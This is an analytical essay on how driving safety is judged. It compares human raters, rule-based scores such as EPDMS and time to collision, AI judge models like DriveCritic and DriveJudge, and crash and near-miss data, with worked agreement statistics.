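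Training also seems to have mattered. At first, only one of the three researchers knew the full list of threats, and the other two gave answers about as inconsistent as the outsiders'. Those two researchers improved after the team added more examples to the instructions. The two outsiders never had that training, so their results do not show that ordinary people can't do the task. But defenders of trained observers would also predict this improvement, which happened without any change to the question.

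Sun and colleagues justify their approach partly by citing Kiritchenko and Mohammad for the claim that comparing pairs is easier than scoring. But Kiritchenko and Mohammad tested groups of four, and said measuring mental effort was beyond their paper's scope. FluidTest needs a direct test in which the same people score and compare the same driving scenes. Without one, it is hard to know how much of the 0.71 comes from comparison and how much from training, scene selection or having only two answers.

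### What counts as a threat

After the first labels, FluidTest uses AI agents to identify the type of threat and check it against written conditions. People review the cases the agents cannot settle. In the final results, Poutine's path added a threat in 65% of scenes, and a second planner, RAP, did so in 51%.

FluidTest uses the word "threat" broadly, so these numbers are less alarming than they sound. Its 32 categories draw on California's driver handbook and include running a red light and failing to yield to a pedestrian. They also include "low efficiency driving", drifting sideways without a clear purpose, and hesitating during a merge. Driving-quality violations were the most common, affecting 33% of scenes for Poutine and 29% for RAP. Collision threats affected 17% and 9%.

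FluidTest counts a scene as a failure if it contains any threat, so driving very slowly for no reason affects the overall result as much as driving towards a parked car. Waymo's rules, by contrast, penalise the safety fault twice as heavily. FluidTest also reports each group separately, so a developer who cares about collisions can use those figures instead of the overall result.

Sun and colleagues then compared their labels with RFS. They sorted the scenes into ten bands by RFS, and 40% of the paths in the top band still added a threat. They conclude that RFS does not reliably track human judgements of safety. They attribute this to noisy scores and the small number of scored paths.

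Their own examples show that several different things can go wrong. In all three, the planner received a perfect 10:

- A planner's path fails to yield to a cyclist, and so does the path that Waymo's rater scored 10. The expert yielded.
- A planner creeps into a junction, as does the path that the rater scored 10. The expert stayed still for the full five seconds.
- A planner heads towards the edge of the road during a left turn. The expert and the path scored 10 both make the turn properly.

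In the third case, the formula failed by giving a bad path the score of a nearby good one. Even a perfectly accurate rater could not have prevented this. In the first two cases, people disagreed, since Waymo's rater approved of the path itself.

Even those disagreements don't necessarily mean that Waymo's raters were wrong. They could see in the recording how the other road users went on to move, while FluidTest's raters saw only the preceding second and were told to count possible future risks. A Waymo rater might accept a path because the cyclist turned out to be far enough away, while a FluidTest rater might reject it because nobody could have known that yet. The 40% figure combines errors in the formula with differences like these, and includes paths that were merely inefficient. It is a good reason to distrust a high RFS as proof of safety, but much weaker evidence against human scoring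 in general.

Disagreements among FluidTest's raters were often about basic facts. Some thought a road was one-way and saw no problem with a planner drifting left. Others missed a small movement towards traffic cones because they had not used the magnifier carefully. Comparing the paths did not prevent either mistake.

### Do different planners fail in the same scenes?

Sun and colleagues also argue that a good measure should pick out the same hard scenes for different planners. They report that Poutine added a threat in 73% of the scenes where RAP did. The overlap was 56% for the worst tenth of scenes by displacement error over five seconds, and 25% for the worst tenth by RFS. They conclude that their measure is the most stable.

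This comparison is misleading because the sets differ so much in size. Poutine added a threat in 80 of the 151 scenes. On average, 80 scenes picked at random would include 53% of RAP's failures, so 73% is less impressive than it looks. The worst tenth contains only 16 scenes, and two random sets of 16 would share one or two. The same shared scenes that make up 73% of RAP's failures make up only 57.5% of Poutine's, so the 73% is also the higher of two possible figures.

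The kappa formula can correct for this if each planner is treated like a rater who flags some scenes and leaves the rest:

| How the hard scenes were chosen | Scenes for each planner | Shared | Shared by chance | Overlap | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added threat | 63 and 80 | 46 | 33 | 73% | 0.33 |
| Worst tenth by displacement | 16 and 16 | 9 | 1.7 | 56% | 0.51 |
| Worst tenth by RFS | 16 and 16 | 4 | 1.7 | 25% | 0.16 |
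| Worst half by displacement | 76 and 76 | 46 | 38 | 61% | 0.21 |
| Worst half by RFS | 76 and 76 | 53 | 38 | 70% | 0.39 |

After correction, displacement has the most stable worst tenth. When the sets are closer in size to FluidTest's, RFS does slightly better than the threat labels. These results weaken the claim that FluidTest finds the most stable set of hard scenes. They are not strong evidence for displacement or RFS, because a few scenes either way would change the figures for the worst tenths.

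The counts also don't match the headline percentages, and the difference is unexplained. The 80 and 63 scenes are 53% and 42% of 151, but the headline results are 65% and 51%. The percentages would match if only about 123 scenes had remained after exclusions. Kappa for the threat labels would then fall to 0.16, the same as for the worst tenth by RFS.

Stability may not be the right goal, because two planners can have different weaknesses and a useful safety test should find both. If one planner struggles with cyclists and the other with roadworks, they should fail in different scenes.

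### One person's preferences

Song and colleagues used a more direct comparison for DriveCritic, an AI model that judges which of two paths is better. They argue that no widely accepted rules exist for scoring subtle trade-offs, such as leaving the middle of a lane to get around a stopped vehicle, so they built 5,730 pairs, each with a human driver's path and an alternative from a library of possible paths. They chose scenes where a common rule-based score was likely to wrongly penalise the human driver for poor lane keeping or slow progress.

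The main author, who had over five years of research experience in automated driving, labelled all 1,166 pairs in the test set by choosing the better path in each. The author refined the guidelines along the way and discarded pairs that were too ambiguous. The team then checked that the labels followed the guidelines. Song and colleagues acknowledge that they relied on one annotator and did not measure agreement between raters.

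People had even less input into the training labels. For pairs that traded lane keeping against progress, Song and colleagues assumed that the human driver's path was better. For pairs that differed only in progress, they had OpenAI's GPT-5 choose, and it matched the author's choices on 82% of such test pairs.

Song and colleagues describe the finished DriveCritic model as aligned with human experts, but they compared it with only one expert, an author who was also helping to build the system. The model agreed with him or her on 76% of the test pairs. Without a second person's labels, we can't tell how good that is. If two experts would agree on only 80% of these pairs, the model is close to the best result anyone could expect, but if they would agree on 98%, it makes many mistakes that an expert would not.

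The makeup of the pairs also casts doubt on the result, because the author preferred the human driver's path in 912 of the 1,166 pairs (78%). A judge who always chose the human path would have beaten the model. DriveCritic could not simply follow that rule, because its input did not show which path was the human's. But a model could do well on this test by recognising paths that look like human driving, with little understanding of why they were better.

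Discarding ambiguous pairs also makes the test easier. For example, FluidTest's researchers trained a small AI model to predict whether people would see an added threat, and it was 72% accurate on the full test set. When they removed the scenes on which people had disagreed, its accuracy rose to 100%, although very few scenes seem to have been left.

Sun, Xie and colleagues (2026) later reviewed the DriveCritic pairs for *DriveJudge*, removed further cases "without clear preference" and kept 862. If they started with the same 1,166 pairs, they rejected about a quarter, even though the original author had kept only pairs that seemed clear. This suggests that another expert would often have hesitated over the labels. It is the closest thing to a second opinion on them, though not a fully independent one, because the two teams shared some members.

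They also say that GPT-4 chose the labels and people verified them, whereas Song and colleagues say that the main author labelled every test pair. This matters because a person checking an AI model's answer may accept a choice they would not have made alone.

For its own data, DriveJudge dropped comparison and asked people whether a stretch of driving was reasonable in its context. The paper argues that choosing between two paths does not give either one a quality score, which a developer needs to rank a larger set of paths. The resulting labels cover 33,577 two-second clips, 15% of which showed unreasonable driving.

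## The view that physical measures and rules should do the judging

People who hold this view would rather calculate how safe a scene was than ask someone. The same code returns the same answer every time it runs on the same recording. The calculation can also be fast. Jiao, Calvert and colleagues (2025), in *Learning collision risk proactively from naturalistic driving data at scale*, needed less than a millionth of a second to calculate a version of time to collision (TTC) for one moment of an encounter. Anyone who doubts the answer can open the code and find the speed, distance or threshold that produced it, whereas nobody can check that the reasons a rater gives for a score are what led to it.

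The argument is strongest where engineers have more events than people can watch. The European Union has required automatic emergency braking on new cars since July 2024, and manufacturers need to know how often their systems brake for no reason. Engineers usually have people review test-drive recordings and decide whether each activation was justified. These raters can easily get this wrong. If the system brakes for an object that isn't there, they may still approve because the street looks busy and dangerous.

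### Three engineers and a rule

Betschinske and Peters (2025), of the Technical University of Darmstadt, compared raters with a rule in *Improving AEBS Validation Through Objective Intervention Classification Leveraging the Prediction Divergence Principle*. They wrote a simple braking program and ran it on drone recordings of real traffic, so no real car braked because of it. The program would brake moderately when the time to collision fell below 1.6 seconds and fully when it fell below 0.6 seconds. Most of the recorded driving was on highways, but nearly all the activations they evaluated came from junctions and roundabouts.

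Their rule counts an activation as justified if the car would otherwise have hit the other road user. To check this, software moves both along their recorded paths, but keeps the car's acceleration fixed from the moment the program predicted a collision. If their outlines touch within the prediction period of up to five seconds, the braking counts as justified, and otherwise as a false alarm.

Three people with a background in automotive engineering watched the events replayed from above. They rated four statements on a five-point scale: that a driver would want the car to intervene, that the situation was critical, that a collision would have happened without slowing, and that the braking was justified. They then saw the rule's result and rated their agreement with it. Betschinske and Peters excluded incomplete recordings and suspected data errors, which left 204 events. Under the rule,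 36 were justified and 168 were false alarms.

| Row label in the results | Krippendorff's alpha | All three gave the same answer |
|---|---|---|
| Situation criticality | 0.711 | 69.1% |
| Collision likelihood | 0.655 | 72.1% |
| Intervention | 0.642 | 70.6% |
| Overall label | 0.697 | 73.0% |
| Agreement with the rule | 0.120 | 76.0% |

The first three labels are not in the order in which Betschinske and Peters list their questions, so those figures may be matched to the wrong questions. Either way, alpha for the four main questions is between 0.64 and 0.71, around the 0.67 they treat as the minimum for acceptable reliability.

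When judging whether the braking was justified, the engineers differed less from the rule than from one another. On the five-point scale, their answers were on average 0.40 points from each other's and 0.31 points from the rule's result, counted as a 5 or a 1. The third engineer was an exception, further from the rule than from either colleague because he or she often chose "neutral" or a "somewhat" answer.

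The rule is evidently a good stand-in for these three engineers, but this result doesn't show that it judges danger better than they do. The average of their answers would also be closer to each engineer, on average, than the engineers were to one another.

The rule's software had a clear advantage in checking geometry. In 38 events, the recorded outlines of two road users overlapped, which Betschinske and Peters treated as a possible tracking error. They had told the three engineers to flag such overlaps, but each engineer flagged only between 50% and 97% of them, and there was one that all three missed. A program can find every overlap in the data by comparing coordinates.

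In the last row of the table, the engineers gave identical answers most often but had by far the lowest alpha. All three strongly agreed with the rule in 155 events, which accounts for the entire 76%. Chance alone would produce most of that agreement, as with the rare near misses in the kappa example. Alpha therefore depends heavily on whether the engineers objected to the same events, and it was low because they rarely did. At least one was neutral or disagreed in about 35 events, but a second did so in only six of them. The engineers had also just seen the rule's result, which may have made them more willing to accept it.

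The engineers' objections reveal weaknesses in the rule. At least one engineer was neutral or disagreed in 21 of the 36 events that the rule counted as justified. In 18 of those 21, the driver was still accelerating or had only started to brake lightly, and a tiny change in speed would have prevented the collision. The rule assumes that the driver would have carried on the same way, while an engineer might reasonably expect an ordinary driver to ease off.

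The disputed false alarms were all close passes. Because the rule counts only contact, it treats a car that misses a cyclist by ten centimetres as never having been in danger. Betschinske and Peters considered counting small gaps as well, but they had no threshold that would suit every scene. A gap that is alarming beside a cyclist at speed is normal in a queue of cars. This is a serious limitation for grading near misses, since the rule treats every near miss as harmless unless slowing down prevented the collision.

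Betschinske and Peters advise against replacing human labels entirely until someone improves the rule. For now, they propose using it to check raters' answers or to suggest labels in advance. Checking afterwards seems safer because the rater has already judged the event independently.

### A driving score made of nine rules

Developers of planners already leave much of the judging to rules. One widely used score is the Extended Predictive Driver Model Score (EPDMS), which Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, use in the second version of a benchmark called NAVSIM. The planner proposes a path for the next four seconds, and software simulates it and runs nine checks:

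EPDMS = (four penalties multiplied together) × (weighted average of five scores)

The penalties cover collisions that are the car's fault, leaving the drivable area, driving in the wrong direction and running a red light. Each is 1 if the car does nothing wrong and 0 for a full violation, and some can also be 0.5. A single 0 makes the whole score 0, so a planner can't make up for a crash by driving smoothly. The weighted average gives progress and TTC a weight of 5 each, and lane keeping and two kinds of comfort a weight of 2 each.

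The score predicts performance in a full simulator fairly well. Cao and colleagues found a correlation of 0.89 between the two across 83 planners, while a planner's average distance from the human driver's path predicted almost nothing about its simulator performance. But the simulator also scores planners by rules, so this shows only that one set of rules can predict the results of another that takes more computation. Cao and colleagues do not claim that their score predicts safety on real roads.

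Rules also depend on human judgment, because someone has to choose the weights. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a scoring system for the CARLA driving simulator that multiplies a planner's score by 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.7 for running a red light and 0.7 for driving too slowly. Many people would object to treating the last two as equally bad, but the weights are public, so they can see what they disagree with.

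### Why good drivers lost points

Song and colleagues tested EPDMS on the trained human drivers in NAVSIM's recordings, who should have scored close to 1 if EPDMS measured good driving. They averaged 0.92 on the training scenes and 0.90 on the test scenes. They lost almost no points for collisions or TTC, but did lose points for progress, lane keeping and comfort.

The lane-keeping score falls to 0 if the car is more than half a metre from the centre of its lane for over two seconds. The progress score compares the distance travelled with the distance a reference planner would have covered, regardless of why the human driver slowed. Song and colleagues looked at low-scoring scenes and found drivers doing sensible things, such as moving slightly out of lane to pass a stopped vehicle.

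Suppose a truck has stopped at the side of the road and is partly blocking the lane. One car moves 0.8 metres to the side for three seconds and passes it. Another stays in the centre of the lane, slows down behind the truck and covers 70% of the reference distance. If both do everything else perfectly, the scores are:

- passing the truck: (5 + 5 + 0 + 2 + 2) ÷ 16 = 0.875
- slowing behind it: (3.5 + 5 + 2 + 2 + 2) ÷ 16 = 0.906

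The car that slows down scores higher, and would continue to until it had lost 40% of its progress. If the first car had to enter the oncoming lane, the penalty for driving in the wrong direction could halve that car's score or reduce it to zero.

Cao and colleagues had anticipated this problem and designed a filter that ignores a violation if the human driver committed the same one in the same scene. But the original code did not use the filtered results in the overall score, as *DriveFuture* (2026) and *CausalDrive* (2026) explain. *SimScale* (2025) reports a score of 90.3 out of 100 for the human drivers, in line with Song and colleagues' result. *Reinforcing End-to-End Autonomous Driving Safety via Negative-Aware Planning* (2026) reports 97.9 with the corrected code.

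The finding that expert drivers score only 0.90 to 0.92 therefore no longer holds for the corrected score. The new figure still isn't much evidence that the rules measure good driving, because the filter removes the penalties for the human drivers' own violations. A planner that stays in its lane where the human nudged around a truck can still score well, while one that nudges where the human happened to wait still loses points. A planner also loses no points for copying a human driver's mistake, a risk that Cao and colleagues acknowledge, since human driving "is not always a gold standard for safety."

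The correction also weakens the claim that rules are repeatable. The same human driving scored about 90 or 98 depending on the version of the code. Cao and colleagues warn that even updating a standard numerical library can affect the results. They ask developers to submit planners to a shared leaderboard instead of reporting their own scores.

### When road users turn, brake or react

EPDMS gives TTC as much weight as progress, and the Darmstadt program uses TTC to decide when to brake. TTC's assumption of constant speed and direction works reasonably well when one car is steadily catching up with another on a straight road, but less well in the scenes that are hardest for raters.

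Turning is the simplest case. After 1.5 seconds, a car going round a bend with a 12-metre radius at 6 metres per second (22 km/h) is over 3 metres from where a straight-line projection would put it, about the width of a lane. The projection can therefore predict a collision with someone standing safely on the corner and fail to predict one with a pedestrian on the crossing that the car is turning towards. Betschinske and Peters used curved projections to reduce this error, but even a curved projection can't predict a turn that the driver hasn't started.

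Braking causes a different problem. Suppose two cars are travelling at 15 metres per second (54 km/h), 10 metres apart. The gap is not closing, so there is no TTC, although the second driver is much too close. The first car then brakes at 8 metres per second squared. One second later, if the second driver has not reacted, the gap is 6 metres and closing at 8 metres per second:

TTC = 6 m ÷ 8 m/s = 0.75 s

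An event with no measurable danger has become critical within a second. *Advances and Applications of Computer Vision Techniques in Vehicle Trajectory Generation* (2023) describes a modified version of time-to-collision (TTC) that takes acceleration into account. This helps only once the first car is braking, because before then there is no acceleration to include. *PRISMA* (2023) points out that such versions replace the assumption of constant speed with new assumptions.

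The hardest case is when road users react to one another. In the left-turn scene with a cyclist and a pedestrian, the driver might swerve away from the pedestrian and into the cyclist's path. Until the swerve, the car and the cyclist may not be on a collision course, so calculating TTC for each pair gives no warning. A low TTC can also exaggerate the danger if the driver has seen the pedestrian and is about to stop.

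A simulation can include reactions, but someone has to decide how each road user would react. In the first version of NAVSIM, other road users repeat their recorded movements, as *MORE* (2026) describes. In the second, simulated cars respond to the planner, but pedestrians still follow their recorded paths. If the planner's car cuts in front of a pedestrian, the simulated pedestrian keeps walking, even if a real one would have jumped back.

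Jiao and colleagues, at Delft University of Technology, measured how much these limitations matter in practice. They tested several measures on 2,591 crashes and near misses from the American driving study, along with 3,777 periods of safe driving. When the alarm was set to catch at least 80% of the dangerous events, 87% of alarms from a two-dimensional version of TTC were correct. When it was set to catch at least 90%, only 67% were correct, so about one alarm in three was false. TTC is still useful, but setting it to catch more of the dangerous events produces many more false alarms.

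Their own measure, GSSM, did better, with 81% of alarms correct at the stricter setting. It uses a neural network trained on ordinary driving to estimate how unusually small a gap is for the circumstances, such as the road users' speeds. A score of 3 means the gap has an even chance of being the smallest in 1,000 comparable encounters. Training the network requires no examples of crashes or human ratings of danger. But GSSM measures how rare a gap is, so if drivers in the training data often follow too closely, following too closely will look normal. It also lacks some of the transparency that makes simple formulas attractive.

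The test favoured GSSM in one respect. The recordings do not identify which nearby road user the car almost hit, so Jiao and colleagues chose one by a vote among the measures, most of which were versions of GSSM. Although GSSM was trained without human ratings, the test also depended on human judgement, because the driving study's analysts had decided which events were near misses.

### AI models that choose the rules

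Some researchers want to keep the rules but let an AI model decide which ones apply. They use vision-language models, which take in images and text and produce text. In DriveJudge, Sun and colleagues give such a model four frames from a driving clip, each with a forward camera view and an overhead map. The model labels each of seven rules "useful" or "questionable" for that scene. Ordinary code then calculates a result for each useful rule and combines the results into a score. For example, when a car enters the opposite lane to get around roadworks, the model can switch off the lane rules while the code still checks for collisions.

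This division of labour makes sense because the models are poor at judging distances. When Sun and colleagues asked general-purpose models to score clips directly, the results were close to guesswork. DriveJudge did much better on 1,083 test clips that people had labelled reasonable or unreasonable. Given one clip of each kind, it would score the reasonable one higher 79% of the time, compared with 58% for EPDMS and 50% for guessing. EPDMS was at a disadvantage because Sun and colleagues had deliberately collected scenes in which its rules gave human driving low scores. DriveJudge's best accuracy was 84%, compared with 77% for calling every clip reasonable.

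DriveJudge matched the human choice on 83% of the pairs of paths from DriveCritic, a real improvement on the 71% that always choosing the human driver's path would have scored. But Sun and colleagues removed 304 pairs as ambiguous, and the published counts imply that the original label had favoured the human driver in all of them. Song and colleagues' annotator had preferred the human driver in exactly 304 pairs where the alternative differed only in making more progress. If these are the same pairs, then whenever two paths in the cleaned test differ only in progress, the label favours the faster one, and a judge that undervalued caution would lose nothing on those pairs.

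AI judges are also less consistent than a formula. Song and colleagues found that their DriveCritic model changed its choice in 18% of pairs when they swapped the order of the two paths.

The added context made little difference to how the planners ranked. DriveJudge scored all eight planners that Sun and colleagues tested higher than EPDMS did but ranked them in almost the same order, with only two adjacent planners swapping places. The rules' mistakes in individual scenes seem to affect different planners about equally. A developer choosing between planners may therefore need only the rules, while an investigator looking at one near miss has more reason to want a judge that considers context.

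That judge will repeat the mistakes of the people who labelled its training data. Sun and colleagues asked people only whether each clip showed reasonable driving, then worked out from the answers which rules should apply. If an annotator called a clip reasonable, the researchers treated any rule on which it scored badly as irrelevant to that scene, even the collision and TTC rules, which the model's instructions describe as always critical. An annotator who failed to notice a cyclist could therefore teach the model to ignore the rule that had detected the danger.

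Testing the judge against more human labels might not expose this. Sun and colleagues do not report how often their annotators agreed, so readers can't tell how many labels a second person would have changed. If 10% of the labels were wrong, a judge that was right about every scene would score 90%, and one that had learned the annotators' mistakes could score 100%.

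## Do raters who agree also judge danger correctly?

Good agreement between raters rules out a lot of random error, because raters who make unrelated mistakes will disagree, but it doesn't rule out mistakes that everyone makes. If raters can't tell from the footage how fast a car is going, they will probably all underrate the danger of the same fast scenes and still agree. The filmed conflicts from 1984 may be an example, since raters' grades matched one another much more closely than they matched an objective measure.

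To detect a mistake that raters share, researchers need to check the grades against something other than more raters' grades. They can use crash records, computed risk or expert consensus, but all three have serious weaknesses.

### Crash records, computed risk and expert consensus

Crash records come closest to what engineers care about. A report by the U.S. Department of Transportation describes them as the usual measure of junction safety, but one that requires people to crash before engineers learn anything. Crashes are also rare. The large American driving study recorded about one per 3,600 trips.

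A crash record also can't show whether a rater graded one particular near miss correctly. If an encounter had a one-in-fifty chance of ending in a crash, a rater would be right to call it dangerous, even though it would usually end harmlessly. Crash records can only test judgements across many encounters. Suppose raters gave each of 1,000 encounters a one-in-fifty chance of a crash. If they were right, about 20 would end in one. But raters usually give grades instead of probabilities, so even this check is rarely possible.

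Risk can be computed for any scene with good enough measurements, but nobody has shown that the formulas are right. He, Happee and Wang (2023), in *A new computational perceived risk model for automated vehicles*, point out that the thresholds for measures such as time to collision (TTC) lack empirical support. When a rater and a formula disagree, either could be wrong. Some formulas also aren't independent of raters. He, Happee and Wang designed theirs to predict how much risk drivers feel and tested it against drivers' ratings, so it can't show whether those ratings were correct.

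Expert consensus is the easiest standard to obtain, and Lightburn used it to mark her students' grades. It works well for checking whether trainees have learned a method. But experts can share a mistake too, and a trainee who notices a danger they all missed will lose marks for it.

### What 1,378 people saw in 210 photographs

Studies of perceived risk often use a fourth standard, the average rating of a large crowd. *Predicting perceived risk of traffic scenes using computer vision* (De Winter, Hoogmoed and colleagues, 2023) used 210 dashcam photographs from ordinary drives around Karlsruhe in Germany. The online study was open to people from any country and paid 25 US cents. Each participant rated 100 of the photographs from 0 to 10 for how risky the situation was for the driver. After the researchers removed people who had rushed, hardly varied their answers or taken part twice, 1,378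 remained, and each photograph had about 653 ratings.

The averages were stable across groups of participants. When the researchers split the participants into two halves, the two sets of averages correlated at 0.98. Averages from people who drove less than once a month correlated at 0.96 with those from people who drove more often.

Individuals were far less consistent. The mean correlation between one person's ratings and the crowd's averages was only 0.41. For about one person in twenty, the correlation was zero or negative.

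These results are compatible because averaging removes random error. If a typical person correlates at 0.41 with a very stable average, two people picked at random should correlate at about 0.41 × 0.41, or 0.17. A standard formula then gives the reliability of an average from n raters, where r is the correlation between two of them:

reliability = n × r ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Each half of the crowd supplied about 326 ratings per photograph, which gives a reliability of 0.985, close to the 0.98 that de Winter and colleagues found. With fifty raters the reliability would be 0.91, but with three it would be only 0.38. Three trained raters watching near misses should do better, because the crowd was untrained and saw mostly uneventful driving, but their average would still contain a lot of random error.

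De Winter and colleagues also tried to predict the crowd's averages with a simple model. Software counted the people in each photograph and measured how large the road users appeared, a rough guide to how close they were. The predictions correlated with the averages at 0.62. Adding the speed of the camera car raised this to 0.75, better than almost 99% of the participants.

The model predicted the crowd's answers better than the participants did, but this doesn't show that it judges danger better. The researchers had fitted it to the crowd's averages, which the participants never saw.

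People thought a scene was less risky the faster the camera car was going (a correlation of −0.63), even though they couldn't see the speed in a photograph. Drivers slow down where a street is narrow, busy or winding, so a low speed is a sign that the scene looked difficult. But in any given scene, driving faster makes a crash more likely and more harmful.

The photograph with the highest rating showed an oncoming car close by. De Winter and colleagues think a video would have worried people much less, because it would have shown that the camera car had almost stopped. None of the raters knew this, so asking another thousand people wouldn't have helped. Missing information is only part of the explanation, since earlier studies with video also found that people saw less risk in faster scenes.

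### What averaging can and cannot repair

Suppose a scene deserves a 7, but the footage makes the car look slower than it was, so raters give it a 5 on average. Individual ratings also vary around 5, with a standard deviation of 2. Averaging n ratings divides this random error by the square root of n but leaves the shared error unchanged:

total error = √(shared error² + random error²)

| Raters averaged | Random error | Shared error | Total error |
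|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 653 | 0.1 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The first few raters make the average rating much more accurate, but as more are added, it settles on the wrong answer. If a large crowd were split in half, both halves would give the scene an average rating of 5, and their near-perfect agreement would look like accuracy even though both were wrong.

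Some shared errors do little harm. If raters graded every scene two points too low, an engineer could still use the grades to find the worst scenes. Many national differences in the Delft study were of this kind. Americans gave the photographs an average of 3.8 out of 10 and Ukrainians 2.4, but the American averages for each photograph correlated at 0.82 with those of a combined group of Ukrainians and Russians. Two random groups of the same sizes would have correlated at about 0.86. Errors that affect some scenes more than others are worse, because they put the scenes in the wrong order.

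### When raters are used to a hazard

An error shared by one group of raters is easier to spot when another group doesn't make it. In *Risk perception* (2020), Bazilinskyy, Eisma and colleagues showed 800 people from 71 countries sixteen one-minute dashcam videos from India, Venezuela, the United States and Western Europe. Participants pressed a key whenever the situation felt risky.

In one video, the driver was straddling two lanes of an Indian highway and came across a stationary car. Participants from India saw significantly less risk in this than those from the United States or Venezuela. They also pressed the key less when motorcycles and other two-wheelers were close by. A panel of Indian raters might well have agreed that these moments were fairly safe.

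Familiarity could also help, since Venezuelans were better than others at noticing some inconspicuous roadworks in a Venezuelan street. Replacing local raters with outsiders would therefore remove some errors and introduce others.

It is less clear whether the Indian participants were wrong about the stationary car. To press a key, they had to notice a hazard and decide it was worth reporting. Bazilinskyy and colleagues describe an earlier study in which Chinese drivers reported fewer hazards than Spanish or British drivers but were just as good at predicting what would happen next. The Indian participants may have seen the car and thought it was nothing unusual. Whether they underrated the danger depends on how often drivers hit such cars, which key presses don't measure.

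Some evidence suggests that raters were accurate when comparing regions. Every group tended to find the Indian videos the riskiest, which matches statistics showing that Indian roads are dangerous. But this is a weak test because there were only four videos from each region, and it provides little evidence about whether people can rank individual scenes.

### A large study that removed dissenters

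In *Perceived risk evolution in automated driving inferred from large-scale discrete ratings*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) simulated 105 motorway events in which an automated car had to deal with braking or merging traffic, and cut each event into six-second clips. Each of 2,164 licensed drivers watched 84 clips and rated the most dangerous moment in each from 0 to 10.

That should have produced 181,776 ratings, but the researchers analysed 141,628, about 22% fewer. They had removed a person's ratings for an event if the correlation with the group's average for the same clips was below 0.3.

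Removing raters who disagree with the others is a sensible way to catch people who weren't paying attention, but it also removes anyone who noticed a danger that the others missed. The remaining ratings are bound to agree better, so their agreement can't count as evidence that they are right. De Winter and colleagues avoided this problem by screening for people who answered too quickly or varied their ratings too little, without checking whether they agreed with the other raters.

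People seem to have relied heavily on distance when rating the clips. In events where the car ahead braked, the initial gap had an effect size of 0.32 on the ratings, compared with 0.006 for how hard that car braked, which ranged from gentle braking to an emergency stop. Part of this contrast comes from the design, because the gap was visible from the start while the braking affected only some clips. Braking mattered more in an earlier simulator experiment. He, Happee and Wang report a formula fitted to its results, in which shrinking the smallest gap from 25 metres to 5 adds 4.0 points to the perceived risk, and braking at 8 metres per second squared instead of 2 adds 1.2.

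Raters seem to pay less attention to speed than to acceleration. In *Research on a Driver's Perceived Risk Prediction Model Considering Traffic Scene Interaction*, Yang, Huang and Hu (2025) had 42 people continuously rate about 24 minutes of real driving shown on three screens. Acceleration clearly affected the ratings, but the effect of speed was not statistically significant at the usual threshold. It would be worrying if raters shared this tendency, because speed largely determines how badly people are hurt. The Swedish and Virginia Tech grading systems both require observers to estimate speed.

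A single rating can also hide how long the danger lasted. He, Li and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate how perceived risk rose and fell within each clip. In one clip, the automated car followed another closely the whole time, and perceived risk both peaked and averaged at 5.4. In another, the car ahead braked suddenly, and perceived risk peaked at a similar 5.1 but averaged only 2.8.

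Even with over 140,000 ratings, the researchers could establish only what people found risky, not which clip was more dangerous or whether people gave distance too much weight. They say they did not try to calibrate perceived risk against objective risk.

### Do near misses say anything about crashes?

Researchers need crash data to check whether the ratings are right. *Evaluating the Relationship Between Near-Crashes and Crashes* (Guo, Klauer and colleagues, 2010) used data from an earlier American study that put cameras in 100 cars for about a year and recorded 69 crashes and 760 near misses. Sixty-nine crashes are too few for most statistical purposes, so the researchers asked whether they could pool crashes and near misses.

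Pooling would be harmless if every situation produced the same number of crashes per near miss. It didn't:

| Situation | Crashes | Near misses | Crashes per 100 near misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry road | 51 | 654 | 8 |
| Wet road | 13 | 98 | 13 |
| Free-flowing traffic | 41 | 244 | 17 |
| Denser but stable traffic | 7 | 191 | 4 |
| Conflict with the vehicle ahead | 15 | 380 | 4 |
| Single vehicle | 24 | 48 | 50 |

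Half of the near misses involved the vehicle ahead, but these conflicts rarely ended in a crash. Drivers who nearly ran off the road were much more likely to crash. Someone who judged danger by counting near misses would therefore focus too much on conflicts with the vehicle ahead and too little on running off the road.

Guo and colleagues found that pooling near misses with crashes consistently made risk factors look less dangerous than crashes alone did. For example, suppose ordinary driving includes one hour on wet roads for every eight on dry roads. Using crashes alone, the odds ratio for wet roads is (13 ÷ 51) ÷ (1 ÷ 8), or 2.0, so wet roads appear to double the odds of a crash. Adding the near misses lowers the ratio to (111 ÷ 705) ÷ (1 ÷ 8), or about 1.3. Near misses make up 92% of the pooled events, so they largely determine the pooled ratio.

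Guo and colleagues call the pooled estimates conservative, because a factor that still looks dangerous is probably at least that dangerous. Such estimates are useful for finding hazards but risky for ruling them out, because a factor that doubles the odds of a crash could look almost harmless.

One likely reason for the difference is whether the driver reacted. Drivers took evasive action in 95% of the near misses and 66% of the crashes. When the conflict was with the vehicle ahead, they reacted in all 377 near misses with a recorded response but in only 5 of 14 crashes. Some of this gap is built in, because a near miss is defined as requiring evasive action. Guo and colleagues argue that this requirement does no harm because a reaction isn't itself a risk factor. But sleepiness and distraction are risk factors, and they do much of their damage by preventing a reaction, so a collection of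 near misses will tend to leave out cases where the driver was too sleepy or distracted to react.

Near misses are still linked to crashes. For each additional near miss, a driver's expected number of crashes was 1.23 times as high. This probably overstates the link, because the regression did not adjust for how far people drove. Someone who borrowed a car for one afternoon would usually have neither a crash nor a near miss. The same problem affects the very strong correlations across road surfaces. Dry roads had the most crashes and near misses largely because people did most of their driving on them.

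The *Behavior Based Predictive Safety Analytics Pilot Study* reports that in the later, larger driving study, drivers' scores for sensation seeking and self-reported violations correlated at around 0.2 with near misses but at only 0.02 to 0.1 with crashes. Correlations with very rare events tend to be low, so the gap may be smaller than it looks. Still, a trait that predicts near misses doesn't necessarily predict crashes equally well.

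### Does grading the near misses help?

Guo and colleagues counted every near miss equally, whether the driver had a second to spare or a tenth of a second. McClafferty and Walker suggested that severe near misses might resemble crashes more closely than milder ones do. If so, raters' severity grades would have a practical use.

*Re-evaluating the Use of Near-Crashes as Surrogates for Crashes*, published by Virginia Tech in July 2026, tested this with 2,000 near misses from the larger driving study. Raters graded the events by hand under a structured protocol. The researchers then compared the near misses with crashes at four levels of severity and with samples of ordinary driving, and used machine learning to find which variables best predicted severity. They concluded that near misses can inform safety models for high- and moderate-severity events. Near misses were less satisfactory as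 substitutes for extreme crashes, which engineers most want to prevent.

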